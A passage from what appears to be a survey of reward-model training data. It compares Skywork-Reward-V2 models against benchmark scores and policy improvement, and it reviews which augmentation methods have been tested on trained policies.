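| New model, Qwen3 4B | 93.4 | 77.8 | 38.2 | 50.2 |
| New model, Llama 8B | 96.4 | 85.8 | 40.9 | 52.3 |

For both policies, reward models with higher average scores over seven benchmarks produced larger improvements. On RewardBench alone, the Gemma model scored higher than the new Qwen3 model, even though the Qwen3 model trained better policies. A broad set of benchmarks may therefore predict policy improvement when a single one doesn't, though four reward models are too few to be sure.

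These results also conflict with the idea that a reward model must come from the policy's own family, because the best Qwen policy learned from a reward model built on Llama. Skywork's much larger and more varied training data may have made its reward models less sensitive to the source of a response. The Skywork team took the training prompts from its own preference data, which probably favoured the new models, given how much matching prompts mattered in Malik and colleagues' results.

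Skywork's human evaluation tested only the reward models, not the policies trained with them. On the team's own set of unseen pairs, the new Llama model matched human judgments 81.2% of the time, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o and 72.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The policy tests compare finished reward models, so they can't isolate the contribution of human guidance. Measuring that contribution would require training another policy with a reward model whose data only machines had curated.

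### Which methods have reached a trained policy

Researchers have trained policies with reward models from several augmentation methods, but people judged the main comparison for only two, judge labels and contrasting prompts, in experiments from 2022 and 2023. Language models judged the policies for West-of-N, for the richer distillation in *RM-Distiller* and for the paraphrases of close pairs in *MARS*. Researchers tested the policies for pairs cut from web pages on maths problems with known answers, and those for human-guided curation in *Skywork-Reward-V2* on chat benchmarks.

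The evidence for LENS, which creates preference pairs without generating text, comes from best-of-16 selection and from a policy trained on the selected responses, not from reinforcement learning. The evidence for SSRM's confidence threshold and RMBoost's edited responses is mainly accuracy on preference pairs, as it is for *Self-Taught Evaluators* and GenRM, which train judges.
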